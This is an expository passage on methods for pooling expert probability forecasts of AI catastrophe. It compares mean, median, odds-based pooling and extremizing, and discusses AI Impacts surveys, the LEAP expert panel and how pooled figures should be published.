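| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

For the original forecasts, the highest result is about 18 times the lowest, a wider gap than the one between the AI experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

The mean is the probability you should hold if you think one of the five experts is right but have no idea which. High forecasts dominate it. The expert at 50 percent contributes 10 of the 15.2 points, while the two lowest contribute about a fifth of a point between them, so a sceptic could lower their forecast a thousandfold with almost no effect on the mean.

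The median doesn't depend on how far away the other forecasts are, so nobody can move it by exaggerating. This is useful when an expert makes a wild guess about a subject outside their field. But the median would also be 5 percent if all five experts had written 5, so it doesn't show how much they disagreed.

For the geometric mean of odds, the clerk divides each probability by one minus itself, which gives odds of 1/999, 1/99, 1/19, 1/4 and 1. She multiplies the five together and takes the fifth root, which is about 1/24, or a probability of 4.0 percent. Moving from 0.1 to 1 percent multiplies the odds by about ten, as does moving from 50 to 91 percent, so very low forecasts have a lot of influence. A single forecast of zero makes the result zero, whatever the other forecasts are.

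If all five experts learn of a finding that multiplies their odds by four, this rule also multiplies the pooled odds by four, which raises the pooled probability from 4.0 to 14.4 percent. The clerk gets the same result whether she pools before or after the news. The order matters with the mean, which gives 30 percent if the experts update first and 42 percent if she averages first and then updates the average.

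*Extremizing* means pushing a pooled forecast further from some starting point, here by raising the odds to the power 1.5. For the three experts who each said 31 percent, the right exponent for their shift from the base rate was three if their evidence was separate, and one, which changes nothing, if they had all found the same evidence. Choosing an exponent is therefore a claim about how much separate evidence the experts hold. For people who have read the same essays, an exponent of 1.5 counts those essays more than once.

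Extremizing also requires a starting point, and the simple formula assumes even odds, which is why it pushes 4.0 percent down to 0.9. If the five experts instead started from a base rate of 0.1 percent, their evidence has moved them up, and applying the same exponent to that movement gives 21 percent. Starting from 1 percent gives 8 percent. AI catastrophe has no agreed base rate, and there is no record of similar questions from which to choose the exponent, so there is no good reason to extremize these forecasts.

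The choice among the other rules depends on why the five estimates differ. If they are noisy readings of much the same evidence, the median or the geometric mean of odds is a sensible summary. A government that thinks any one of them could be right, and can't tell which, should use the mean, because its expected losses depend on the chance that the most worried expert is right.

### What AI researchers answer

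AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the organisers write individually to every author they can reach from the leading publication venues, don't mention risk in the invitation, and pay respondents about $50. In the 2023 survey, each person was randomly given one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One asked about the chance that future AI advances would cause it, another added "within the next 100 years", and the third asked about the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it.

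The median answer was 5 percent for two versions of the question and 10 percent for the one about losing control. Losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to catastrophe, so the narrower question should not have had the higher answer.

Researchers answered the next edition in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. The table compares its results, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), with the 2023 results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The probabilities are answers to the general version of the question.

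| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Answers analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that every occupation can be automated | 2116 | 2098 |

The median doubled from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when few people have changed their minds. Across the three versions of the 2024 question, 51 percent of respondents put the probability at 10 percent or higher. If two in every hundred had answered 5 instead of 10, the median would have fallen below 10 percent, presumably to 5. About a quarter of respondents answered 25 percent or higher, and the median would be the same if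 they had all answered 11.

The two dates in the table are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Rewording the question moved the 2024 answer by 56 years, while a year of rapid AI progress had moved the first date by five. Portfolio reports that the organisers are unsure why the gap is so large.

The format of an answer can matter even more. AI Impacts discusses an experiment in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they had to answer as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of dying from lightning. Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would write 0 or 1 percent, not 5, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who haven't. This is a fair defence against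 the charge that the researchers meant something tiny, but she also says that their answers are rough estimates and that experts' predictions are often inconsistent.

The response rate was 10 percent, so it also matters who replied. Critics suspect that worried researchers were keener to take part. Grace's best evidence against this comes from 2023, when respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about machines smarter than humans gave the same median, 5 percent, as everyone else. Committed activists are therefore unlikely to have produced the figure, but many of the pooled answers came from people who had hardly considered the question. Other gaps may matter more. The organisers think the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at academic venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review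 of the field, warns that such surveys may also attract people who are optimistic about AI's potential.

The pooled figure can depend heavily on who answers. In an extreme case, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent among people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject. They answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the event began.

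Respondents may also have different outcomes in mind. Grace accepts that it is unclear how much of the probability is for extinction and how much for lasting loss of power. Other surveys set a much lower bar. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of becoming catastrophic within five years. "Experts see a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe" could therefore describe either study, though the events are very different.

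Close agreement can reflect shared information rather than a better estimate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the general AI Impacts question. The models' answers clustered around 10 percent, far more closely than the human ones. Like SaferAI's simulated experts, the models share much of their training, which presumably included news reports about earlier surveys.

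### A panel that answers every month

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so a change in its median could come from new opinions or new respondents. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, avoids this problem by questioning the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts that includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote reasons for their forecasts.

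The panelists answer by survey, not in a meeting. Murphy and colleagues mention no exchange of answers between panelists in the summary of their method. However, the institute publishes the results after each survey, so a panelist can read the panel's earlier results before answering a repeated question.

In the spring of 2026, the institute repeated a question it had asked panelists nine months earlier about how important AI would be by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a "technology of the decade", 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 10 a change comparable to the rise of humans. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages hide larger changes in both directions, with 15 percent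 of participants raising their forecasts by more than a full point and 11 percent lowering theirs by as much.

The same survey asked about AGI, which the institute defined as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Reporting only the 2050 date would leave out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't come this century. Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 times 0.5), with the odds becoming even somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

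Some of the panel's short-run forecasts can already be compared with results. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14 percent on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60 percent by 2030. The institute published that figure along with the median, so readers could see that part of the panel expected much faster progress.

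### Uncertainty and disagreement

A pooled forecast can be wide because each expert is unsure, or because confident experts disagree. On questions where panelists gave a range as well as a central forecast, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49 percent of the total variation to individual uncertainty and 51 percent to disagreement between experts.

Suppose three experts forecast the share of working hours in which people will use AI in 2030. Their central forecasts are 10, 20 and 30 percent, each with a standard deviation of 8 points. The average variance of the individual forecasts is 64, and the variance of the three central forecasts is 66.7. Disagreement among the experts therefore makes up 51 percent of the total variance of 130.7, as it did on the panel. The pooled forecast is 20 percent, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points.

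Three experts who all forecast 20 percent with a standard deviation of 11.4 would have the same pooled forecast and spread as the group that disagrees. It would be worth asking the experts who disagree to compare reasons, since one of them may know something the others don't, while those who agree would probably gain more from new data. A reader who sees only the pooled distribution cannot tell which group produced it.

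The even split comes from questions about quantities such as electricity use and test scores. It doesn't show how much of the spread in estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe comes from each source, because someone who answers with a single percentage gives no range around it.

### When a vote share became a probability

A pooled figure can change meaning when it is reported, as one did in LEAP's first report. The institute had described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, "slow", "moderate" and "rapid", and asked each panelist what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts' average for "rapid" was 23 percent. The report wrongly said that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

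One expert might be certain that progress will be mixed and that 23 of every 100 panelists will call it rapid. Another might see a 23 percent chance of a change so dramatic that the whole panel will call it rapid, and expect nobody to call it rapid otherwise. Both should answer 23, but the first sees almost no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while the second puts that chance at 23 percent. The published average cannot show which view is typical.

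Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including a user called titotal, pointed this out, and the institute corrected the report by December 2025. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, the new wording is that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Readers could find the error because the institute had printed the exact question in an appendix. Asking about votes was sensible because a vote in 2030 will settle which scenario came closest and let the institute score the forecasts. Forecasts on the 2026 question about AGI can also be scored by a vote, but that question asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

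Critics also disliked the choice of scenarios. Even in the slowest one, AI could already do about half of freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Someone who expected much less progress still had to predict votes for "slow", just as Anthropic's employees had to tick the same box whether they saw a 1 or a 40 percent chance.

The question's format also determined the pooling rule. The institute normally reports medians, but it used means here because each person's three shares add up to 100, and means keep that total while medians may not. For example, if one person answers 60, 30 and 10, another 10, 60 and 30, and a third 30, 10 and 60, the median for every scenario is 30 and the medians add up to only 90.

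### When nobody holds the middle view

Pooling is most misleading when opinion splits into camps. Severin Field's survey found two clusters of experts, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent that might escape control.

Suppose five of ten experts put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 percent, and the other five put it at 15, 20, 20, 30 and 50 percent. The median is 8 percent, the mean is 13.7 percent, and the geometric mean of odds gives 2.9 percent. All three fall between 1 and 15 percent, where none of the experts' estimates lie. A policy suited to an 8 percent risk might seem excessive to half the panel and reckless to the other half.

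The median is also unstable here. Adding one sceptic to the panel would move it to 1 percent, and adding one worried expert would move it to 15 percent. Whoever selects the panel therefore has more influence over the result than any of the experts. The adversarial collaboration had eleven people on each side by design, so Rosenberg and colleagues sensibly reported two medians instead of one.

It is less clear how far AI researchers in general form two camps. The AI Impacts figures suggest a long spread, with about half of respondents below 10 percent and a quarter at 25 percent or above, but that pattern could occur with or without two camps. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, so any camps on their panel do not follow professional lines. Experts in different camps can also give the same number.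 In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that panelists with similar forecasts gave very different reasons for them. Some thought high company valuations and the rapid building of data centres were signs of a bubble, while others expected AI agents to earn companies much more revenue. A sharp fall in AI investment would fit the first group's view and give the second group reason to reconsider, even though their forecasts had been similar.

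### What to publish beside the figure

The easiest remedy is to publish the distribution. For a panel of five, that means printing 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 50 percent, which takes less space than explaining any pooling rule. For a survey of 1,580 people, a chart of the answers shows whether there are two camps. Quartiles show less but are still useful. If the organisers also print the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds, readers can see how much the result depends on the pooling rule.

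Publishing experts' reasons helps readers find out why the estimates differ, but someone has to summarise them. LEAP's experts wrote more than 460,000 words in three surveys, which few people will read in full. Whoever writes the summary has the same power as a Delphi facilitator, who can reduce a detailed account of a trench to "recent fieldwork". Organisers can limit the problem by also releasing the full text, linked to each person's forecast, so that critics can check whether the summary omits the best argument for an unpopular estimate.

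People who sign a joint report about AI risk could each publish their own probability alongside it, ideally one written down before the drafting began. Readers could then see whether "a serious risk" meant 1 percent to one signatory and 40 percent to another, and could look up each person's record and conflicts of interest. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with current and former staff of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent, which he called absurdly high. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. The organisers admit that they found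 people through their own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented, so an average of these figures would mean little, though each figure still shows what the person who gave it thinks.

Attaching names to estimates brings back some of the pressure that sealed estimates remove. A junior researcher may lower her estimate from 40 percent to 15 if her manager will read it, or raise a 1 percent estimate if her friends all work on AI safety. Panels can reduce that pressure by publishing answers anonymously, with one number identifying each expert's answers, reasons and later revisions. In a field as small as AI safety, though, colleagues may still recognise an expert from her reasons.
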